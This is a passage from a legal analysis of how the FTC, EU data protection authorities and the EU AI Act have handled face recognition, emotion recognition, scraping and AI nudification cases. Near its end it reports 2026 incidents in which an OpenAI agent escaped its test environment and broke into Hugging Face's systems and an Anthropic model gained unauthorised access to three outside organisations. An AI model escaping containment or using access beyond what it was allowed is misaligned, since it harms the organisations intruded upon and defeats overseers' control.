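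The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, told companies that the FTC's Everalbum order appeared to be its first requiring the deletion of work product derived from improperly obtained data. That is doubtful, because Mondaq's *The Crackdown Commences* lists the earlier case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, among such orders. But Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed, while Everalbum was still selling face recognition, so the Everalbum case better showed what a working company could lose.

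Lawyers had trouble reading the order as a rule because neither charge concerned training. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about its face recognition feature and about deleting their photos, but the order required it to delete models as well. These included the model trained on the fourth dataset, which contained only faces from the accounts of users who had agreed to face recognition, though the pop-up had asked them about automatic photo albums and had not mentioned training. Lawyers could infer a narrow rule, that a company that lies about face recognition loses the models it built during that time, or a broad one, that training on customers' faces requires separate consent. In a contested case, a judge would have had to explain how the remedy followed from the violation. The Washington Legal Foundation also noted that the deletion requirement left questions unanswered.

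Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, survived the remedy. In its compliance report, the company said it had closed the app in September 2020, months before the settlement. It confirmed the deletions and said it now trained its products on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and pictures bought from suppliers required to obtain consent. It was still selling face recognition to businesses and governments and advertised its high ranking in accuracy tests. It had lost several years' work on some models, but it could train others.

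The company also paid no fine. Chopra blamed the commissioners, who had approved scores of settlements over deceptive uses of personal data without turning them into a rule. The FTC therefore could not seek penalties for even the worst first offence. On this view, settlements are a poor substitute for rules even for the agency.

### From the photo app to Rite Aid

The FTC used model deletion again in cases against Weight Watchers and Amazon, and in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 and, like Mercadona, scanned everyone to find a few people. The Spanish authority had asked whether a statute allowed this, but the FTC instead objected that the system often failed and that the company had done little to check for failures.

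Rite Aid's watchlist contained tens of thousands of people it suspected of crime or other misconduct. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures were blurred stills or phone photographs. When the software reported a match, employees received an alert on their phones, generally without the confidence score. Rite Aid instructed employees to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

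The complaint (FTC, 2023) describes thousands of false matches that employees recorded between December 2019 and July 2020, although the company had no procedure for tracking them. In those months, the software also sent more than 5,000 alerts to shops over 100 miles from the shop that had listed the person. In one five-day period, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Staff asked customers to leave because of some of these alerts.

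Rite Aid had not tested the face recognition software before using it, and its first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were outside those areas. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores. Staff once called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

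Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* calls the Rite Aid case the first FTC action under Section 5 based on alleged algorithmic bias. According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that it had run a pilot in a limited number of shops and had stopped before the investigation began. Its point about timing is fair, but "pilot" is a less persuasive description of a programme that lasted eight years.

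The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC announced that the company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and make third parties do the same. If Rite Aid later uses another biometric security system, it must tell customers when it adds them to the system and when it acts against them because of a match. It must stop using the system if it cannot control the risks.

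The Rite Aid order clearly draws on Everalbum. It covers models derived "in whole or in part" from the images, which closely follows the earlier wording, and Robin Wetherill, an FTC lawyer, worked on both cases. Such reuse is to be expected within one agency. Deletion probably had little effect on Rite Aid, however, because it had obtained its software from outside suppliers. The ban was the harsher term for a retailer, even one that had stopped using the cameras three years earlier.

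The FTC also published advice for other businesses on the lessons of the case, much as Solove and Hartzog would have predicted. Testing accuracy, checking image quality and training staff are sensible precautions whether or not a court would require them. But the FTC had again settled, and Rite Aid's bankruptcy gave it an additional reason not to fight. The agency also accused the company of breaching a 2010 FTC order, so other retailers cannot be sure how much of the outcome resulted from the cameras alone.

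### LabMD and the order that was too vague

LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, fought its case instead of settling. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, had exposed a file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. In 2008 Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the file-sharing network. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa passed the file to the FTC through an entity it had created for the purpose.

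The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in August 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the FTC had not proved that the laboratory's poor security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The order was meant to last at least twenty years.

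On 6 June 2018 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down the order. Tjoflat, writing for three judges, assumed without deciding that the poor security was an unfair practice, but objected to the remedy. A company that breaches an order may have to pay a penalty for each violation or each day the breach continues, so it must be able to tell what the order forbids. The FTC had identified no specific act that LabMD had to stop. The judge suggested that the order might have been enforceable if it had told the laboratory to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Cease and Desist Order as Unenforceable* quotes him describing the FTC's test as an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

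The ruling partly supports both sides of the debate about settlements. Critics had long said that requiring "reasonable" security gave companies too little guidance, and the court agreed that an order could not require only that. But the judges did not decide whether the FTC had authority over data security, and they accepted that Congress had deliberately let the agency define unfairness through individual cases. Objections to regulation by enforcement are therefore weaker when a judge reviews the cases.

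Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC’s Remedial Powers* suggested that the decision might affect many consent orders, including some outside data security. Model deletion should be fairly safe from a vagueness objection, because a company can tell whether it has deleted a model within ninety days. Rite Aid's duty to adopt "comprehensive safeguards" is closer to what the court rejected, though how close depends on how precisely the order defines them. A company that signs a consent order gives up its appeal, so the FTC can still obtain broad programmes by agreement, although it may have trouble enforcing a vague one.

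The case also illustrates the objection about cost. LabMD won almost five years after the FTC filed its complaint, and by then it had gone out of business. Few small companies would choose to litigate if they expected the same result.

### Rytr and the change of commissioners

Rytr, a small company, sells an AI writing service that subscribers could use to write customer reviews, among other things. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. In September 2024, as part of a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, the FTC alleged that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive consumers and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and the commissioners made the settlement final on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. The order banned Rytr from offering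 any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC later set the order aside.

Ferguson became chairman after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That July, the White House directed the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or withdraw those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 (the date given in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025), both remaining commissioners voted to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's agreement. This was the FTC's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

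The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason as well as the political one. The 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew or should have known that its customers were deceiving people. The service also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would make the makers of pencils and typewriters liable.

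The pencil comparison is overstated, since a pencil does not invent details about a product its owner has never used. The complaint's weakness is more serious because the FTC never claimed that Rytr had noticed signs of fraud. Producing thousands of reviews for one subscriber gives a company some reason to suspect it, but the FTC would probably have had to prove that Rytr noticed before a sceptical judge. The complaint had the same weakness in December 2024, and no judge saw the case then either, but a different majority controlled the commission.

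The FTC's reversal on Rytr is a serious problem for the common-law thesis. A developer whose lawyer treated the Rytr order as law might have dropped a review-writing feature. A year later, the FTC announced that the feature had broken no law. But it also said it would continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law or mislead people about what their AI can do, and cited its order against DoNotPay, which had settled in the same period. It did not criticise model deletion. The model-deletion orders from Everalbum to Rite Aid still stand, but any future majority of commissioners can reverse them in the same way.

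### The Clearview class settlement

Settlements of private class actions receive more judicial scrutiny because a judge has to approve them. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of their biometric data, and Clearview agreed to settle claims by people whose online photos it had put in its search engine. The deal gave them a stake in the company's future value instead of immediate cash. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, vacated it. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that someone representing the nationwide class should have signalled agreement before the lower court approved a deal with such "meager" benefits. The judges thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payday, according to Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement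 tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*. Ever's users had no such protection when the FTC settled with Everalbum. They could comment, and the FTC received two comments from the public, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The Seventh Circuit reviewed only the fairness of the Clearview deal, so its ruling does not establish whether other companies may build a similar database.

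## From single cases to the bans in the EU AI Act

The FTC set aside its order against Rytr with only two votes. A ban in a statute is harder to undo, and it also binds companies that no authority has investigated. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains such bans, and three of them cover practices that European authorities had already encountered in individual cases: collecting images of faces in bulk, reading people's emotions, and making fake nude pictures of real people.

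The bans apply to providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and to deployers, which use one in their work. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the eight original bans, but are not binding.

### Four conditions for the scraping ban

The ban in Article 5(1)(e) applies only if a practice meets four conditions at once:

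1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system creates or expands a face-recognition database.
3. It does so by untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The Commission reads the second condition broadly. A database counts if someone can use it for face recognition, even if it also has other uses and exists only for a short time.

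The third condition, that the scraping is untargeted, is the hardest to apply. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without aiming at particular people. The ban does not cover a tool that collects pictures of one wanted criminal, or one that looks for victims whom human traffickers advertise on social media, because both are targeted. A company cannot avoid the ban by respecting websites' requests not to copy their pages, or by scraping one group after another until it has everybody.

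The line is less clear between these examples. The Commission counts a "pre-defined group of persons" as a target, but sets no limit on the size of the group. A police force that collected every online picture of the people at one demonstration would have defined a group, even if it did not know who belonged to it. The rule against scraping group by group would stop the police from doing this at every demonstration, but not obviously from doing it once.

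Face search engines raise a similar difficulty. The Commission treats a system as targeted if it receives a picture and then searches the internet for that face, and it doubts that the matches form a database at all. This describes a tool that starts searching only once it has the picture. A service that answers within seconds, as Clearview's does, has to compute its templates from everyone's pictures beforehand, so it is untargeted.

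### Whether Clearview caused the ban

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned four practices. Scraping was not among them, although the Hamburg and Swedish authorities had both acted over Clearview that winter. The Council, which represents the member states, did not add a scraping ban in its December 2022 position. The European Parliament added one in its June 2023 position, with wording very close to the final version, and negotiators kept it in the December 2023 deal.

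The ban does not name a company, and neither does Recital 43, which justifies it by the "feeling of mass surveillance". But the Parliament had named Clearview in a non-binding resolution of October 2021 on AI in criminal justice, in which it objected to police use of the company's database and called for a ban on private face-recognition databases in law enforcement. In May 2022, in draft guidelines on police use of face recognition, the EDPB asked for a ban on police use of databases built by indiscriminate scraping.

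So legislators had Clearview in mind, but it is less certain that they were also thinking of the decisions against it. The Parliament's resolution came four months before Italy imposed the first of the EU fines on the company, and it drew on a letter about Clearview that the EDPB had sent to members of the Parliament in 2020, before any decision on the subject. The press reports and that letter would probably have been enough to put scraping on the list of proposed bans. The fines of 2022 came while the Parliament was still working on its text and may have made the ban easier to defend, but the dates do not show that the ban depended on them. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban consistent with the authorities' earlier decisions, which is true but does not establish that those decisions influenced it.

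The main example in the guidelines' chapter on scraping is almost certainly Clearview, although the example does not name the company and the chapter cites no decision by a data protection authority. It describes a company that scrapes faces from "Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Venmo", stores each picture with its web address, and turns the features into hashed templates for comparison with pictures that users upload. Venmo is an odd choice for European guidelines because the American payment app does not operate in Europe, but The New York Times had listed it among Clearview's sources in 2020. The description could have come from the authorities' decisions or from the press.

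The Commission also generalized from those cases, in which each authority had found that one company lacked a legal basis. According to the guidelines, there is no legal basis under the GDPR or the separate EU rules for the police for untargeted scraping of faces to build a recognition database. A new scraper could still dispute this in court, but it could no longer argue that the earlier decisions depended on Clearview's particular failings.

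### What the scraping ban leaves outside

The ban covers creating and expanding databases, so it does not cover a database that existed before February 2025 and has not grown through AI scraping since. Whether the owner may keep using such a database depends only on data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible legal gap for police forces that search older databases, but thinks the EU's directive on police data closes most of that gap because it allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary. The Stockholm court left open whether a police search with Clearview could ever meet that test, so the gap may be wider than the Forum suggests.

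The Act covers a foreign company that places a system on the EU market or whose system produces output used in the EU. Clearview says it has no EU customers, so the ban that most exactly describes its business may not apply to it unless a European police force uses the service again. The GDPR's monitoring rule does not depend on where a company's customers are.

The Commission lists further exclusions:

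- **Other biometric data.** A company that collects voice recordings in bulk to identify speakers falls outside the ban.
- **Training data.** So does a collection of faces for training or testing a model, if nobody uses it to identify the people in it.
- **Image generators.** A developer may harvest faces to build a model that draws fictitious people, as far as this ban is concerned.
- **Scraping without AI.** The ban does not apply where no AI system takes part in the scraping.

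The last exclusion looks generous, since a simple script can download every picture on a website. A company could argue that it used AI only afterwards, to find the faces and compute the templates. The better answer is probably that computing the templates creates the recognition database, and that step uses AI. No court has considered the argument yet.

In all these cases the GDPR still applies, and copyright law may too. The Future of Privacy Forum doubted that the exclusion for image generators took account of how convincing deepfakes had become. The legislature later addressed part of that problem with a separate ban that applies to a system's output, not its training data.

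### Emotion recognition and the Budapest Bank fine

Article 5(1)(f) bans marketing, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Commission adds that the system must work from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, posture or a way of typing. The ban does not cover software that infers emotion from the words of an email. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not allow anyone to identify the person. The AI Act may therefore cover a program that detects anger in a voice without identifying the speaker, even if Article 9 of the GDPR does not.

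The Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, had already fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, in 2022 over its use of this technology. The bank's software analysed recordings of customer service calls, estimated the speakers' emotional state, and helped staff decide which customers to call back before they complained or left. NAIH found that the bank had not properly told callers about the analysis or given them a real chance to object, and it rejected the bank's reliance on legitimate interests.

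The ban's timing and content both suggest that it did not result from this fine. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly required users of emotion recognition to tell people about it, and classed some police and border uses as high-risk. In June 2021, before the fine, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly called for a ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health. The Parliament took up the idea in June 2023 and proposed a ban in policing, border control, work and education. Negotiators kept the ban only for work and education.

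None of the four areas covers a bank's customers. The European Commission comes close to saying this explicitly in its guidelines, where it concludes that Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit a call centre from using voice recognition to track its customers' anger or impatience, although the call centre may not track its employees' anger. The Commission credits the employee example to a 2023 academic paper on emotion recognition at work, and it does not mention the Hungarian decision in the guidelines' chapter on emotions. The legislators were probably not following Budapest Bank, since their ban does not cover the main practice in that case.

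The examples in the guidelines draw the line in several other places:

| Practice | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Supermarket cameras that track whether staff look happy | Yes |
| Supermarket or bank cameras that look for customers about to commit a robbery | No, if they do not track staff and there are sufficient safeguards |
| Emotion analysis of job applicants | Yes |
| Software that infers whether students are interested and attentive | Yes |
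| Eye tracking in online exams to detect cheating | No, unless it also infers emotions |
| A device that warns a driver of fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A language app that reads learners' emotions | Only if an educational institution requires its use |

Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The science behind it is weak, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a vulnerable position. The second reason resembles what the Swedish authority wrote about pupils in Skellefteå, but the GDPR's rule on consent was already based on the same idea.

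The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and an employer may not use it to look for burnout or depression in staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use it to prevent theft. Even when an exception applies, the employer has to check whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. The person who learns of an employee's burnout also decides about promotion, and the employee can hardly refuse the measurement without drawing attention, although an employer could reasonably argue that detecting burnout early is good for staff.

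A bank that did the same thing as Budapest Bank today would still have to comply with the GDPR. The AI Act would also class its system as high-risk and require the bank to tell callers about it.

### Nudification: Clothoff, Grok and the 2026 amendment

Clothoff is an app that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In October 2025 Italy's Garante used its urgent powers to order the operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante objected that the app had no way to check whether the person in the picture had consented and did not mark the results as artificial. It had earlier used the same procedure to stop Replika and ChatGPT, and all three orders applied only in Italy.

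In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that is separate from the GDPR amendments proposed in the same package. It mainly aimed to simplify the Act and postpone some duties, and it contained no new ban.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed minors. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act had no ban that plainly covered the practice.

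By late February, member states were commenting on a Spanish proposal to add a ban. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their views. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the amendment. Ireland was in favour and asked for careful drafting. Slovenia also supported the proposal but warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding any new ban at this stage, because companies needed to know well before August 2026 which rules would apply to them. Finland's objection was fair, since the amendment was meant to give companies more certainty. But the amendment was the only AI law then moving through the legislature, and a separate proposal could have taken years.

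The Parliament voted for its amendments in March and replaced them in June with the version agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok affair. The scraping ban came five years after the first press reports on Clearview.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names neither Clothoff nor Grok, and the states' general comments in the Council paper name no company either. The recitals of the final text refer to "nudification" applications and the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption. Evidence that the two cases influenced the ban therefore has to come from the dates and the form of the ban.

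The dates suggest that the Grok affair influenced the ban more than the Clothoff case did. The Commission published its proposal, without a ban, within weeks of the Italian order, though it may have finished drafting by then. Spain's proposal followed soon after the Grok affair. The scope of the ban also points to Grok. It covers providers of systems, such as Clothoff's, whose intended purpose is to make such material, and providers of general systems for which such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second rule fits a general chatbot like Grok, and a legislature concerned only with apps like Clothoff would not have needed it.

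According to the recitals, a system intended to make intimate pictures of real people must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. This requirement recalls the Garante's complaint about Clothoff. But the ban describes consent in the GDPR's terms, and any drafter who started from the GDPR would have arrived at the same requirement. The Italian order is at most one of several things that made the problem visible.

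### How the nudification ban works

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, counts the two together as the ninth prohibited practice.

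A provider of a general image model needs measures in line with the state of the art that demonstrably prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The recitals suggest filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking its output and acting on reports of abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or learns about. Which measures are reasonable depends on how the provider releases the system, so the developer of an open model that anyone can download has different options from a company that runs its model on its own website.

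The ban covers deployers only if they use the system to make the prohibited material. The Act does not count people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes as deployers, which excludes most people who use an app to digitally undress a classmate or colleague. The ban therefore works mainly through providers, and criminal law has to deal with private users.

The definition of intimate parts leaves out much of what made the Grok affair notorious. The recitals exclude realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, posted under her own photograph without her consent, is therefore outside the ban, and she would have to rely on the GDPR, national rules on the right to one's image, or criminal law. The legislature had reasons to keep the ban narrow. A wider rule would have caught virtual fitting rooms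 for swimwear and much satire, and the recitals describe the ban as closely tailored.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day. One day is too short to judge a law, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. But an operator in the British Virgin Islands can ignore the AI Act about as easily as Clearview has ignored the GDPR. The second rule, for general systems, may be more effective because the large companies it applies to have offices and customers in the EU.

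### Attendance registers and shop cameras

The legislature did not turn the Skellefteå and Mercadona decisions into bans. Article 5 does not prohibit a school from taking attendance with face recognition, or a shop from scanning its customers' faces for people on a list. The ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement. The ban on scraping face images does not cover either case, since the Swedish school used photographs it had registered itself and Mercadona's list came from court orders.

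A classroom camera that records which pupils are present therefore falls outside Article 5, while one that also judges whether they are paying attention falls under the ban on emotion recognition. The GDPR and national statutes still govern the attendance camera, as they do a shop's cameras. Perhaps the legislature saw no need to repeat a prohibition already in Article 9 of the GDPR. A ban would also have stopped member states from allowing such systems by statute with safeguards, as Article 9 permits.

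The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. The term means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. A face-recognition camera over a shop entrance fits this definition, and the one that filmed pupils walking into the Skellefteå classroom probably does too. A canteen system probably doesn't, because pupils take an active part when they look into a terminal to pay for lunch. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible, and their customers also have duties.

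These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory bodies in time. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. Until December 2027, the AI Act adds little to the GDPR for a supermarket with face-recognition cameras. After that, the supermarket will have more duties, but even if its system meets every requirement for high-risk AI, it will still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

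### Lower maximum fines for small companies

For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

With this rule, a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000 under the AI Act for building a database of scraped faces, compared with up to €20 million under the GDPR. The three authorities that each fined Clearview €20 million could not have fined it nearly as much under the AI Act if the company counted as small. Legislators wanted to avoid ruining young companies over a mistake, which makes more sense for a firm that misjudges a difficult category than for one whose whole business is a banned practice.

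### The Commission's first requests

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the Act, and the Commission supervises them through a department called the AI Office. The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can request documents and information, test a model or demand access to it, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the EU. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. Before it orders measures, it usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Such commitments could end cases without a decision on what the law required, much as FTC settlements do.

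The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who was therefore well placed to know, dates its first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Many reports, including Mills's, instead give 1 September, which seems to be the day the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing, as described in TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

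The figure of more than 30 companies in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to the requests about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about protecting the models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use the models after release.

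The Commission did not publish the names. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. These accounts suggest that many of the 30 were less prominent developers, while the best-known laboratories were answering questions informally. Even a lesser-known developer of a general-purpose model is a different kind of target from a school board with one camera, and the Commission approached dozens at once. It seems to have chosen them based on who had failed to reply or publish, which is more systematic than waiting for a television report.

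The largest companies followed. In mid-October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents that summer, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Both incidents involved agents, AI systems that act on computers by themselves. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies.

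One likely reason for disagreement is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models before a company places them on the market (Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington). This exemption could arguably cover an agent that escapes from an internal test. But according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models that broke into Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The exemption would be hard to invoke for Sol if it was already on sale in the EU, while an unreleased model would be a closer case. A decision on this point would matter to every laboratory that tests its models before release. So far the Commission has only requested information, which does not settle the legal question. Stan counts 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating models, so formal decisions may take some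 time.

### No national case under Article 5 yet

National authorities mostly enforce the bans in Article 5, and none appears to have announced a fine for a banned practice by early December 2026. This is partly because many countries were slow to decide who should enforce the Act. Early in 2026, Ireland asked the other member states to consider a German suggestion to either extend the deadline for setting up national supervision or delay infringement proceedings. Data protection authorities also have little reason to wait for a new body when they can act against the same conduct under the GDPR, which has a higher maximum fine for small companies.

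The 2026 amendment will affect who faces the first national case. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it gives the Commission supervisory powers over AI systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission would therefore normally handle a case about a chatbot like Grok on X. It had proposed much of this shift before the Grok affair, so the affair did not cause it. National authorities will still supervise independent app makers and most organisations that only use AI, such as a call centre that measures its employees' moods or a college that scores its students' attention.

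## How authorities choose their first cases, and what the choice does to the rule

An authority usually learns of a new use of AI from a complaint by someone whose data the system uses, a press report, the controller's report of a security breach, or its own staff's searches. The law leaves the authority much less choice over complaints than over press reports.

### How a case arrives

Anyone who thinks an organisation has used their data unlawfully may complain to a data protection authority under Article 77 of the GDPR. The authority must then investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable time. In the GDPR's early months, the Austrian authority investigated each of more than 1,600 complaints and opened only 143 cases on its own initiative, according to IAPP's *GDPR at One*. Complaints and breach reports also guided its priorities.

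A controller must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026) reports that European authorities received an average of 443 such notices a day in the year to late January 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. These notices concern data that someone has lost, leaked or wrongly accessed, so they seldom alert an authority to a new system that works as its owner intended, such as a face-recognition camera, which can be unlawful without leaking any data.

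A press report does not oblige an authority to investigate, so an authority that follows one up is formally acting on its own initiative. Use of this power varies widely by country. The Romanian authority opened and closed 398 own-initiative investigations in 2020, according to the law firm activeMind.legal, while some others rarely use the power. Many authorities announce their priorities in advance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights into the Future of Data Protection Enforcement* compares strategy documents from 15 of them, including Sweden's. Such plans help officials decide which press reports to pursue, as Sweden's probably did with the school in Skellefteå.

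### When an authority may let a case go

In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how freely an authority can drop a case once it has found a breach. A German savings bank had discovered that an employee had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank reported this to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in November 2019, but did not tell the customer, because its data protection officer saw no high risk to him. The employee confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on, and the bank disciplined her.

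The customer found out by chance and complained in July 2020. Within six weeks the commissioner told him that the bank had not infringed its duty to inform him and that no measures were necessary. The customer asked the administrative court in Wiesbaden to order the commissioner to act, and in particular to fine the bank. He argued that an authority that has established a breach must take some measure but can choose which one.

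The Court rejected that argument on 26 September 2024. It held that an authority does not have to use a corrective power, such as a fine, where this is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the shortcoming and ensure that the GDPR is fully enforced (Council of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen*, 2024). A complainant has no right to demand a fine.

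Authorities have limited freedom to choose their first cases. An authority must act whenever a corrective measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It may refrain only in exceptional cases, where the controller has already fixed the problem and will comply in future, and where inaction would not undermine strong enforcement. It must also handle every complaint with due diligence, and a court can fully review its decisions.

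The answer refers to "a breach of personal data", the GDPR's term for security incidents like the one at the bank. But the reasoning is based on the general provisions on corrective powers, so it probably also covers a camera that has no legal basis. Skellefteå's school board would hardly have benefited from the exception, because it wanted to go on using face recognition. Mercadona had a better claim, since it had removed its cameras before the Spanish authority fined it. But Mercadona had designed its system to scan everyone, while the bank had sound safeguards that one employee evaded. If the authority had stayed silent, other retailers would also not have learned whether they could do the same.

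*Land Hessen* concerns the end of a case. Authorities have more freedom at the beginning, when they decide which press reports to follow up and, within limits, how deeply to look into each complaint. The decision about depth matters most where there are many complaints. Euronews (2025) reports that the Irish authority received 11,091 new cases in a year and resolved 10,510, while its staff grew from 213 to 251. That is about 44 new cases per employee, so most cannot get a long investigation.

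### Whether the EU's own test would have picked a school trial

The EU's authorities agreed in Vienna in April 2022 to cooperate more closely on cross-border cases of strategic importance. The EDPB's *Selection of Cases of Strategic Importance* (2022) requires that a case be likely to involve a high risk to people's rights in several member states and meet at least one of six criteria. Cases that meet more criteria are more likely to be chosen. Public debate and media attention are not criteria, though the board's members may consider them.

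The criteria came three years after the Swedish decision, but applying them to the three-week trial with 22 pupils helps to show what kind of case they favour:

1. *A structural or recurring problem in several member states, particularly a general legal issue.* The trial arguably qualifies. Whether pupils or their parents can consent to biometric checks was a live question in Poland and France at about the same time.
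2. *An overlap with other fields of law.* The case turned partly on Swedish education and constitutional law, so the trial meets the criterion literally. The authorities were probably thinking of fields such as competition law, where EU rules apply everywhere.
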